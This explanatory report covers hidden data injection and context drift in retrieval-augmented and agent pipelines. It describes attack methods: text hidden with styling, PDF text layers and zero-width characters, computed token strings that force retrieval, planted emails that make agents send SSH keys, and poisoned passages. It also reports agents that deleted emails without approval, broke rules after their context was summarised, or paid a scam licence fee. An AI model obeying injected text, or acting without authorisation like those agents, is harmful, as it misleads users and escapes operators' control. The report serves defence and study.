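# Preventing hidden data injection and context drift in language model pipelines

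## How outside text reaches a language model, and two ways it goes wrong

Hidden data injection and context drift are two ways a system built on a language model can end up using text that nobody approved. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. On its own, it can use only what it learned in training, which ends at some date and leaves out private material such as a company's files. Developers work around this by building the model into a pipeline, a series of software steps that gathers text, gives it to the model and uses the output.

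A model's context is all the text it receives for one response. That includes the instructions of the operator (the organisation running the system), the user's request, passages fetched from elsewhere, results from tools such as a search engine, and notes from earlier in the run. Users usually see only their own request and the answer, and on a busy system the operator does not read the rest either. In hidden data injection, someone puts text into that unread part. In context drift, the contents degrade as the run goes on, without anyone tampering with them.

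### From a document to an answer

The standard way to supply outside text is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches passages relevant to a question and the model answers from them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name and the design in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They wanted a model whose knowledge people could inspect and revise without retraining it.

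Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into short passages, or chunks. Lewis and colleagues split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A separate model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the passage is about, so passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The system stores these lists in an index.

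When a question arrives, the system embeds it too and scores the stored passages by how close they lie to it. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the question's embedding q and the passage's embedding d:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The top of the fraction is the inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the lists' lengths when each is treated as an arrow, and dividing by it leaves a score that depends only on direction. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If q is (3, 4) and d is (4, 3), the inner product is 24, each arrow has length 5, and the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Arrows in the same direction score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. The 2020 design ranked passages by the inner product alone, which gives the same order as the cosine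 whenever all the passage embeddings have the same length.

The system keeps the k highest-scoring passages, the "top k", and ignores the rest. Lewis and colleagues trained with k set to 5 or 10. They joined each passage to the question, had the model calculate how probable each answer was, and combined the results, giving more weight to passages with higher retrieval scores. Most later systems skip the weighting and paste all k passages into one context before the model writes its answer.

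The 2020 experiments also showed that swapping the index for a newer one updates the information available to the model. This is the main attraction of RAG, but it also means that anyone who can change the collection can change the answers. The similarity score measures how closely a passage matches the query's subject and does not reflect who wrote it. In this report, "standard RAG" means a system that ranks passages by this score without checking who wrote them.

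### The benefits assistant

In a hypothetical case, a public agency runs an assistant that answers questions about a benefit, with k set to 3. An applicant asks for the income limit for a single person. The agency's own passage correctly gives it as $15,000. But someone has planted a nearly identical passage in the collection, and it puts the limit at $65,000.

| Passage | Similarity to the question | Reaches the model? |
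|---|---|---|
| How to apply and what proof of income to bring | 0.86 | Yes |
| What counts as income | 0.84 | Yes |
| Planted: the limit is $65,000 | 0.83 | Yes |
| Agency's own: the limit is $15,000 | 0.82 | No |

The assistant replies that the limit is $65,000, which is faithful to the context it received. The correct figure ranked fourth, a hundredth of a point behind third, so it never reached the model.

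Such a narrow margin is realistic. In *RAGShield*, a study of government RAG systems, Patil (2026) changed a tax deduction in a passage from $15,000 to $65,000 and found a cosine similarity of 0.9998 between the two versions. Their scores can therefore differ by at most about 0.02 for any question. Across 174 such alterations to 12 passages in the style of government documents, the average similarity was 0.9989 with one embedding model and 0.9979 with another. Changing an amount by $50,000 moved the embedding no further than changing it by $1.

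Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many embedding models embed a passage by averaging the vectors of its tokens. If a number takes up t of the passage's n tokens, replacing it can shift the average by at most t/n times the largest shift in any one token's vector. This bound does not depend on how much the number changes, and it shrinks as the passage gets longer. The score is therefore good at finding passages about income limits but close to useless for telling a right limit from a wrong one.

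### One sequence of tokens

Once the system has its passages, it combines them with the rest of the context. Chat systems keep some track of where text came from. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives every message a role: system (OpenAI itself), developer, user, assistant (the model's own messages) or tool. The surrounding application sets the role, and the model cannot. When the model calls a tool, the software adds the tool's response to the conversation as a new message and runs the model again. This can happen many times before the user gets a reply.

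System messages outrank developers' instructions, which outrank users' instructions. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking source grants it, so by default a model should not follow instructions in a fetched web page. OpenAI trains its models to follow this rule, but says its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. The software converts the messages into tokens, and the model processes the operator's instructions and the web page as parts of one sequence.

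Security specialists tend to compare this with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison is misleading. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the typed text separately from the command, so that the database engine never executes it. Language models have no equivalent, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Marking some text as data, or training the model to give it less weight, makes the model less likely to obey it, but neither enforces a boundary between instructions and data. David C thinks it quite possible that there will never be a complete fix.

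### Injection: instructions and falsehoods

Hidden data injection means placing text in a model's context without the user or operator seeing it. The text counts as hidden even if it is plainly visible on a public web page. Hidden data injection takes two forms.

In indirect prompt injection, the outside text contains instructions that the model may obey. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides an instruction in a CV, telling the model in a recruiter's scoring system to approve the application. In the benefits case, someone might plant a passage instructing the assistant to send applicants to a fraudulent website.

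Knowledge poisoning means planting false passages in a collection so that the model repeats them as fact. The $65,000 passage is an example. It contains no command, so a filter that searches for commands will miss it. Even a model that perfectly ignored instructions in fetched text would still be vulnerable, because the operator built the system to repeat facts from that text. A defence can therefore work very well against injected instructions without stopping poisoning, so the significance of any reported success depends on which form the researchers tested.

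Injection can happen at several points. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the pipeline into six stages: the external sources, ingestion and indexing, retrieval, assembly of the context, generation, and delivery of the response. Of the 64 attack papers it reviews, 42 describe attacks made before retrieval. Most of these attacks plant content in the collection, where one planted text can affect many questions over a long period. Only 4 of the 56 defence papers defend mainly at those early stages. These counts show where researchers have looked and may be a poor guide to how often real attackers use each route.

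### Drift: when nobody attacks

Context drift is the gradual loss or distortion of the information and instructions a model is working from. This definition follows *Drift No More?* by Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), who distinguish context drift from "alignment drift", a departure from intended policies or values. They also question the common assumption that drift must grow without limit, because it levelled off in their tests.

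This usually happens because a long conversation or task exceeds the number of tokens a model can accept at once. ChatGPT then drops part of the history, giving priority to keeping the newest and most relevant material, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know which parts remain. Other systems use compaction, which replaces earlier context with a shorter summary so that the run can continue. Suppose the applicant mentions at the start that she supports two children, but forty messages later the summary no longer includes this. The assistant then quotes her a limit of $15,000, which applies to a different household.

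A model can also lose track of information that is still in its context. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, describes screenshots piling up until they crowd out what the task depends on. Some of what matters, such as unsaved work, never appears on the screen. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) isolates a related failure called "state drift", in which the agent acts on an older or incomplete version of a fact even though the current version is in its context, so better retrieval does not help.

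Source drift happens outside the model, when the content behind a reference changes after someone has checked the reference. In *Scholarly Context Adrift*, Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016) separate "link rot", where a page vanishes, from "content drift", where the address still works but the page no longer holds what the author cited. This report calls the second problem source drift to avoid confusion with context drift. Unlike a vanished page, a changed page gives the reader no error message, and they found changes behind more than three quarters of the references they could compare with an archived copy. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) refetched the sources cited in a set of 2023 AI answers and found that 16.0% of the addresses no longer served the cited content.

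*Still Fresh?* (2026) describes how whole collections also change as people add, delete, update or reorganise documents. If the agency raises its limit to $15,600 in January, an assistant working from a stored copy will keep quoting last year's approved figure of $15,000. An assistant that fetches the live page will get the new figure, but also anything else added to the page since the last check.

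Tests are less trustworthy for injection than for drift, because injection involves an attacker who chooses the error and can change tactics after studying the defence, whereas drift needs no attacker and does not change in response to being measured. The difference hardly matters to the applicant, who in either case gets a wrong figure, stated confidently and based on text that nobody approved for the purpose. Injection can also happen through source drift, when someone who controls a web page waits until an operator has checked it and then alters it.

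### Who can write to the context

Operators and users write to the context knowingly. The table lists the others who may be able to.

| Writer | Way in | In the benefits example |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Web pages, forums, open code repositories | A web search returns a page with a false limit |
| A correspondent | Emails, attachments, support tickets | An uploaded letter contains instructions to the assistant |
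| An insider | Direct access to the collection or the operator's instructions | A staff member edits the figure in the official passage |
| A tool provider | The tool's description and its results | An outside eligibility calculator returns a wrong figure |
| The model itself | Earlier replies, summaries, saved notes | A summary leaves out the two children |

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) includes most of these in its list of attackers, which is sorted by what each can reach. It groups the public with correspondents, as people who control content that a system may later fetch or summarise. The two are worth separating, because an operator can stop searching the open web much more easily than a benefits office can stop accepting letters. Natanzi and Tang also warn that the categories overlap, since an attacker may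 begin as an ordinary user, poison a public page, wait for the system to retrieve it, and use the agent's resulting behaviour to gain further access.

Unlike the others, the model can do damage without bad intent. If it summarises a poisoned page and saves the summary, the falsehood returns in a later session as one of the model's own notes, with nothing to show that it came from an outside source. Xu and colleagues list several attacks that plant records in an agent's memory to influence later decisions. In such cases the text has lost its provenance, the record of where it came from and what has happened to it since.

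### Hashes and signatures

Two ordinary computer security tools help establish provenance. One is a hash, a short, fixed-length string that a program computes from a text. Changing even one digit of the text practically always produces a different hash. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), a study of which websites AI search tools cite, compared hashes of page text between daily samples to tell whether the pages had changed.

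A digital signature is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from a text. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this keyholder signed exactly this text. The signature does not show that the text is true because, as Patil points out, an insider with a valid key can change a figure, sign the altered document and pass every check of its origin.

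## How hidden instructions and planted falsehoods get into the context

A person and a language model can receive different text from the same document. A browser draws a web page from HTML, which contains the words, and CSS, which sets their colour, size and position. CSS can make words invisible, for example by giving them the same colour as the background or placing them beyond the edge of the screen. Designers hide text for ordinary reasons, such as keeping a menu closed until someone clicks on it.

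Many pipelines read web pages with a text extractor, which pulls the words out of the HTML and discards everything else. The extractor does not render the page or apply its CSS, so white text on a white background comes out the same as the rest.

### What survives extraction

Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, tested hidden instructions on a home-built system of AI agents. Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions to AI assistants, five invisible to a reader and one in a visible note. The extractor dropped two of the invisible ones, one in an HTML comment (a programmer's note that browsers do not display) and one in alt text (an image description meant for screen readers). The other three came through as ordinary page text, along with the visible note. One of the four that came through was an instruction to say that the subscription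 was free, although the page gave its price as £52.

Saxton then asked about the bins from a phone, through a run set up like a scheduled job, and through a research agent that could run commands, write files and send email. All three gave the right price, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and did not act on them. Saxton checked and found no new files, tasks, emails or agents. Extraction had let the instructions in, and only the model's judgement stopped them from working. Saxton does not rely on that judgement, because the next page will use different wording.

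A PDF can similarly contain drawing instructions for the page and a separate text layer that software uses for searching and copying, and nothing guarantees that the two match. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a test with two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical in print, each with five problems and an optional challenge. The text layer of one version also contained a sixth problem, a request for the AI to identify itself, a request involving a cryptographic signature, and a line from *The Shining*. Claude and Codex, two AI assistants, each received both versions in fresh sessions, with the same neutral request for a complete answer sheet.

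Neither assistant added anything when given the clean quiz. When given the altered quiz, both correctly solved the sixth problem and noted that it was not on the printed page. Neither complied with the signature request, repeated the film line or visibly answered the question about its identity. Codex wrote that it was treating embedded notes to AI as content and not as instructions, but it still solved the extra problem.

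Howard ran each combination once, so the four answer sheets cannot give a failure rate. They do suggest that hidden text is more likely to work when it looks like part of the task, as a sixth problem does in an algebra quiz and a request for a signature does not. In the benefits office, a hidden line stating a lower income in an uploaded letter would also look like part of the task.

Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, ran a much larger test on 6,200 pages written like social media posts. They put the pages through a complete RAG system with several older open-weight models, and told the models not to follow any instructions in the retrieved text. The percentages below are the share of questions on which the model followed a planted instruction anyway.

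| Hiding place | What it is | No defences | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden spans | Text that the styling switches off | 34.0% | 5.0% |
| Off-screen text | Text positioned outside the visible page | 30.1% | 4.6% |
| Alt text | Image descriptions | 27.8% | 4.8% |
| Zero-width characters | Characters that take up no space on the screen | 23.2% | 4.2% |
| ARIA labels | Other labels for screen readers and similar tools | 9.6% | 5.1% |

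The average rate was 24.9% without defences and 4.7% with all three: a program that strips hidden elements, another that cleans up unusual characters, and a rule that every sentence of the answer must cite a passage. Each defence works against different attacks. Stripping hidden elements cut the rate for hidden spans to 12.3% but left the rate for zero-width characters at 23.0%, while cleaning up unusual characters cut the rate for zero-width characters to 7.8%. On 2,350 real web pages, the undefended rate was 22.7%, and it rose to 28.9% when Guo and Wei switched to adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with the defence in mind.

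Alt text got through in this benchmark but not in Saxton's test, because the two pipelines extract text differently. Operators therefore have to test the extractor they use. Attackers also don't have to hide their instructions. Guo and Wei attribute 49% of the attacks that still worked after a defence to instructions in the visible body of the page, where there is no reason for a cleaning program to remove anything.

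Extraction also destroys the evidence that the text was hidden. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) took 100 different injected instructions from live web pages and asked 13 models to summarise the pages, giving each model each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction 3.9% of the time when the page was plain text and 1.1% of the time when the HTML was left in. Small models given plain text had the highest rate, 8%.

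Errors explain part of that gap. When pages included their HTML, 20.3% of runs ended in an error, mostly because the page did not fit in the model's context. But a third format, a structured outline of the page as the browser draws it, caused errors in only 3.5% of runs and also had a 1.1% success rate. That supports Khodayari and colleagues' view that models use clues about what is visible. In six runs, the model pointed out the malicious instruction but still followed it.

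Instructions can be hidden in more than web pages and PDFs. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted them in file names, configuration files, archives and the output of other programs. The attacks succeeded in an average of 19.6% of runs across 19 models.

### Getting retrieved

The idea that outside text could take control of a model in this way dates from early 2023, when chatbots were first gaining access to search engines and email. People already knew that users could override a developer's instructions by typing in their own. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out that someone other than the user could carry out the attack, and named this indirect prompt injection.

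"Not What You've Signed Up For" (2023) demonstrated indirect prompt injection on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the Edge browser. Instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them. The paper also tested applications built on GPT-4 and described possible aims of an attack, including stealing data, spreading fraud, distorting summaries, making the service unusable, and emailing copies of the instructions to other people. An injection could outlast the session if the system saved it to memory. The paper showed that these attacks were possible but did not estimate how often they would work.

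They also left open whether a RAG system would retrieve the planted text. When a user has a page open, its text goes straight to the model, but in a RAG system, planted text first has to rank above thousands or millions of other passages to reach the top k. Most later experiments skipped this step by putting the malicious text directly into the context, or by having the user ask for the "latest email" when the latest email was the malicious one.

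In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security 2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues tested the missing step, which is whether the malicious text gets retrieved. They used 11 standard search collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, on subjects such as finance, medicine and news. For each of 100 questions per collection, they added one malicious text and checked whether it reached the top five results. A plain injected instruction never did, in any collection. A command to ignore earlier instructions scores low against a question about travel expenses or income limits because it is not about either subject.

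But the same text reached the top five almost every time when they put a short, specially computed string of tokens in front of it. On seven of the collections, 5 to 10 tokens were enough for near-perfect retrieval. On the two hardest, around 15 tokens typically raised the rate above 80%. Computing the string cost $0.21 per targeted question with an embedding model from OpenAI or Voyage AI, and at most $0.76 with the most expensive model they tried.

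The tests on all 11 collections used a single embedding model. Eight others were tested on one collection of financial questions to see whether they were safer. Seven retrieved the malicious text every time, and OpenAI's did so 90% of the time. Larger and newer models were not clearly safer.

The attack requires the attacker to add a text to the collection, guess roughly what users will ask, and have some idea of which embedding model the system uses. A string computed for one small Qwen model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's model, but strings computed for OpenAI's model worked 74% of the time on average across the eight models. Chang and colleagues did not test systems that combine embeddings with keyword search or use a second model to re-rank the results. Many commercial systems do one or both, so the near-total success rates may not carry over to them.

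The size of the collection made no visible difference, but the attack succeeded less often when many genuine documents closely matched the question. In the 8.8-million-passage collection, the fifth-closest genuine passage had an average similarity of 0.82 to the question when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. An agency with a dozen pages on the income limit is therefore harder to attack on that question than on an exemption it mentions only once.

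They then tested whether retrieval led to real damage, using emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. They chose one employee's mailbox, had a model write ten questions that its owner might often ask, and planted one malicious email for each question. Each email was meant to make the assistant run a program that sent the user's SSH keys (secret keys for logging in to other computers) to the attacker. The user only asked for a summary of emails on some ordinary topic.

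In a multi-agent system, where one model assigns work to others that search the mail, handle files or run code, GPT-4o ran the program in 80% of trials with the most effective version of the email. When a single GPT-4o agent did everything, the rate was between 2% and 4%. Chang and colleagues think the difference may come from how the work was divided. The agent that runs code receives only code from another agent, never the suspicious email or the user's question, so little in its input would lead it to refuse.

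GPT-4o was not safe in general when it worked as a single agent. When the malicious email asked it to send a phishing link to everyone in the address book, a request closer to routine office work, it did so in at least 92% of trials. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this result is weak evidence about current models, which a later section covers. The retrieval results are less likely to become outdated in the same way, because they depend on the embedding model rather than the model that writes the answer.

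### Being believed

A planted falsehood faces the same competition for a place in the context. Once there, it has to win out over whatever else the model has to go on. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set this out as two conditions. Let Q be the question, R the false answer the attacker wants, P the planted passage and D the rest of the collection:

- Retrieval: P is among the k passages in D and P together that are most similar to Q.
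- Generation: a model given Q, with P as its only context, answers R.

A passage can meet one condition and fail the other. For example, a page that discusses income limits at length without stating a figure may rank first and still do no harm, while a page that persuasively states a false limit has no effect if it ranks fiftieth. The $65,000 passage in the benefits example met both conditions because it ranked third and stated the figure plainly.

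Zou and colleagues assumed an attacker who can't see the collection or query the model, but can add a few texts, for instance by editing Wikipedia or publishing a website. They planted five passages for each target question in a collection of 2,681,468 genuine ones. The system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions. Fewer than two passages in a million were planted for each question, but that ratio doesn't matter because the model receives only the top k retrieved passages.

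The number of planted passages also matters. These experiments usually set k to 5, so five planted passages can take every place and leave the model with nothing that contradicts them. This is close to the generation condition, which considers P on its own. With only one planted passage, up to four genuine ones remain, and some may contain the right answer. When Chang and colleagues repeated the attack with one passage per question on Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023, it succeeded on 58% of questions. The 97% figure comes from a different model, so the drop is only a rough guide to how much the extra four passages help the attacker.

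Later research focused on attacks that need only one false passage, which is easier to plant and harder to notice than five. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduces CorruptRAG, which uses one text per question and outperformed earlier attacks on several datasets. Another group, Chang, Li and colleagues, describes a second single-passage attack, AuthChain, in *One Shot Dominance* (2025). It targets questions that require the model to connect several facts, such as where the founder of a certain company went to school. The false passage has to fit with the facts around it and outweigh what the model learned in training, which may include the right answer. Across six models, AuthChain succeeded more often than earlier attacks.

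In RAG, true passages sometimes outweigh false ones, but the model doesn't follow the majority unless someone has built the system to do so. An attacker who needs only one place in the context can concentrate on making that passage more convincing than its neighbours. For questions about a private organisation's own rules, the model also has no training knowledge to fall back on.

### What people have found outside laboratories

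Khodayari and colleagues made the best available measurement of how common injected instructions are on the web. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection, then checked the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about the subject. Among 1.2 billion addresses, they found 9,676 pages with a real injection, or about 8 per million, on 285 hosts (roughly, websites).

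The true number is higher by an unknown amount. The search could not find injections that were worded unusually, written in most languages other than English, placed behind a login, or shown only to AI visitors. It also could not find planted falsehoods (knowledge poisoning), because counting those requires checking facts rather than searching for wording.

The team also used two other search services to find more examples, though not to estimate frequency, which brought the collection to 15,387 injections. About 70% were in places browsers never display, such as comments and the technical headers a server sends with a page. Most of the rest were in the page itself but hidden by styling, or had disappeared by the time the team checked again. Only 236 were plainly visible. The table lists the injections' main purposes, and some injections count under more than one.

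| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Promoting a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

Most of these injections come from a dispute between website owners and the companies that collect their pages. In the Common Crawl part of the collection, the site's own operator wrote roughly 81% of the injections. An operator who tells AI systems not to train on a page uses the same method as an attacker but is hardly one in the usual sense. The 13 attempts to steal data are closer to what security specialists worry about, but they are a tiny share of the total.

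Google reached a similar view in *AI threats in the wild*, an April 2026 post that also draws on Common Crawl. Its researchers mostly found pranks, attempts to rank higher in AI recommendations, and notices telling AI agents to stay away. The malicious examples were few and crude, and some looked like experiments by the site's author. Repeated scans showed a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the number of cases, so the rise could be a handful of pages or a great many.

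Security companies, which look specifically for malicious sites, have found more deliberate attempts. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes 12 live cases. One scam page selling "military" glasses contained 24 separate injection attempts, all meant to get an AI ad reviewer to approve the page. Other pages tried to make an agent send $5,000 to the attacker, delete a database, write only positive reviews of a spa, or output the word "cabbage" five million times.

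Visible text was the most common method in Unit 42's data, at 37.8%, which is very different from Khodayari and colleagues' figures. The two groups collected their pages differently, and neither sample represents the whole web. Unit 42 also says it knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working against a deployed ad-checking system.

Email is harder to survey because it is private, and the evidence comes mainly from companies that sell email filters. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) reported malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) covers a phishing email that Barracuda described in October 2026. It contained a password-protected attachment for the human recipient and hidden text for the recipient's AI assistant. The hidden text could make the assistant describe the message as legitimate or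 urgent when summarizing the inbox. The email came from a public-sector domain and carried a trusted spam score, which helped it get past filters that judge a message by its sender. Barracuda did not state how widespread the campaign was.

Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026) reports a much larger number from the same company, more than a million phishing attacks containing text that recipients could not see. The hidden text was harmless padding meant to make the emails look innocent to automated scanners. It exploited the same difference between what people and software receive, but it contained no instructions for an assistant, so these attacks should not be counted as prompt injections.

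Evidence that anyone has lost money or data is much thinner than evidence of attempts. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026, shows how the two kinds of evidence get confused. The company found a website posing as software documentation. It contained hidden text saying that AI coding agents had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. Zscaler built an agent that could make payments, with no real money and no spending limit, and four of the 26 models it tried in the agent paid for the key.

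Zscaler also found a site impersonating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text on the fake site described it as authoritative. No model accepted the fake site when the real one was there for comparison. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one arrangement of the test, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another.

These were laboratory results obtained with live attack pages. The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but none for the small amount the page asked for, as SC Media also reported. Zscaler suggests they may have come from earlier attacks. The page also tried to trick human programmers, so a payment of the right size would not have proved that an AI agent sent it. Zscaler's report documents no financial losses, but OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated summary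 in an incident database, states that the campaigns resulted in some.

Chang, Bao and colleagues cite EchoLeak as a real-world incident in which a poisoned email extracted sensitive data without the user doing anything. It is important as a demonstration because the usual advice not to click on suspicious links would not prevent such an attack. But they name no victim, and a working exploit does not show that anyone used it to steal data.

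Some successful attacks would probably never be discovered. Khodayari and colleagues' collection includes 48 injections that promote a job candidate to automated screening systems. If one of them worked, the recruiter would see a high score for the candidate and have no particular reason to question it.

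## How context drifts during long runs and when sources change

A system can also go wrong when the text it was given was correct and honest when written. In the benefits example, the applicant said early on that she supports two children, and forty messages later the assistant quoted her a limit for a different household. At least four things could have caused this, and each has a different remedy. The conversation may have grown so long that the model used her information badly. Earlier replies that treated her as single may have led later ones to do the same. A summary may have left out the children. Or the agency may have changed its rules for families after the assistant saved a copy of the page.

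### Longer inputs

A model can start to do worse long before its input reaches the token limit its developers state. This could be because the model fails to find the relevant passage, and *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tests whether that is the whole explanation.

Researchers took short problems in arithmetic, school maths, general knowledge and programming, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between the evidence and the question in each one. In separate runs, they asked the model to copy out the evidence and the question exactly, to check that it could still find them. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, copied 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, as many as when the problems were short, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

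The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space, and then blocked the model from attending to the filler. With the filler blocked, the model had the same words to work from as in the short problem, only further apart. Llama's score on adding three numbers from a list still dropped from 97% to 47%, and Mistral 7B, another small model, dropped from 66% to 32%.

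Larger models did better. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 lost no points on the addition task. On school maths, GPT-4o lost 7 points and Gemini gained 6. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reports that 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it has an interest in short contexts, but Du and colleagues found the same general pattern.

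More recent results are milder. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents long jobs, such as replicating a research paper or rebuilding a program from scratch, and forced compaction at different points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which accept about a million tokens, scored about the same wherever compaction happened. GPT-5.3-Codex, which accepts 400,000, scored 0.38 on paper replication with compaction at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 from 260,000 upwards, so it did better with a longer context and fewer summaries. These results don't isolate the effect of length, because harm from a longer context could cancel out the benefit of fewer summaries. But these models clearly don't deteriorate at 30,000 tokens the way Llama did.

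Extra text can also damage one part of a task without affecting the rest, which a single score for the whole task can hide. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-8B a ledger with 400 steps. At each step the model had to copy a code, add two numbers and raise a counter by one. In 20 runs without extra text, the counter was never wrong. When Serval put a block of irrelevant prose before every step, the counter went wrong in all 20 runs and rarely recovered, while the copying and adding showed no clear change.

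### Inherited mistakes

A model's context includes the earlier replies in the conversation, and the model tends to carry on in the same way. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, studied this with a simulated hedge fund. The system prompt told each agent to maximise profit, while messages during the run pressed it to cut emissions instead. They scored drift from the money the agent had invested:

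drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / T

A is the money in stocks that fit the goal, M is the money in stocks that go against it, and T is the total budget. An agent scores 0 if all its money is in stocks that fit the goal, 0.5 if the money is split evenly between the two kinds, and 1 if all of it is in stocks that go against the goal.

All the models except the old GPT-4o-mini showed little or no drift over 30 steps when they started from scratch. Menon and colleagues then gave the models a 30-step history in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, and ran them for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The "thinking" versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reason before they act, usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently across the ten runs.

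In a harder version, the agent had to cut emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini managed the portfolio until ten steps after the switch, when another model took over. Most of the new models put fresh money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the green ones they had inherited, and only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Similarly, an assistant that takes over a half-finished case from another might ask all the right questions from then on but leave the wrong household size that was already in the form.

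Developers can't rule out drift by testing whether a model obeys the system prompt over the user. Qwen3-235B ranked third on a direct test of this but still drifted, while some models that scored very badly resisted drift better. Menon and colleagues also ran a simulated emergency room, where the inherited history had a different effect, so the hedge fund figures may not apply to other tasks.

### Rules lost in the summary

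In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, posted that she had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete her inbox. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on that incident. They asked an agent running the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, and told it not to act until they said so. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary at 100,000 tokens. Afterwards they sent a message such as "continue", and in 30 sessions the agent deleted emails without approval. In 28 of those, the summary had dropped the instruction to wait.

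Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested the same failure on seven models. Each episode gave the agent a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then filled the session with harmless work and requested something the rule forbids. With the full history in context, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of episodes. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 and zero for GLM-5.1. For comparison, models that had never received the rule did the forbidden thing 47% of the time.

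The summary seems to cause the violations. In the compacted episodes that Chen checked, some of which included an attacker, agents broke a rule in 38% of the 315 episodes where the summary had left it out and in none of the 90 where the summary had kept it. When Chen had models work from each other's summaries, GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 53% of episodes using DeepSeek's summaries, compared with 7% using its own. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) also reports that agents exceeded their authority 87% of the time when the summary left out the restrictions, but never when they had the full context or a summary that kept the restrictions.

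Compaction increased violations most for rules specific to one organisation. These rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for rules such as not leaking secret keys, which models tend to follow anyway because of their training. A benefits office depends on organisation-specific rules, such as requiring the assistant to ask about dependants before quoting a limit. However, Chen's summaries were very short. When Chen reduced the maximum summary length from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, so a system with longer summaries should do better than the headline figure.

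Salle and colleagues tested whether rules stayed in an agent's summaries over repeated compactions. Their program-rebuilding task has three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. Models varied widely, with Claude Opus 4.6's summaries omitting 0.51 rules on average and GPT-5.3-Codex's omitting 2.73. The task scores did not reflect these omissions because they measure whether the program works. An agent can reread its own files to check its progress, but the rules were only in the context. Salle and colleagues could not show that losing the rules led to cheating, since the cheating they observed had begun before the first compaction.

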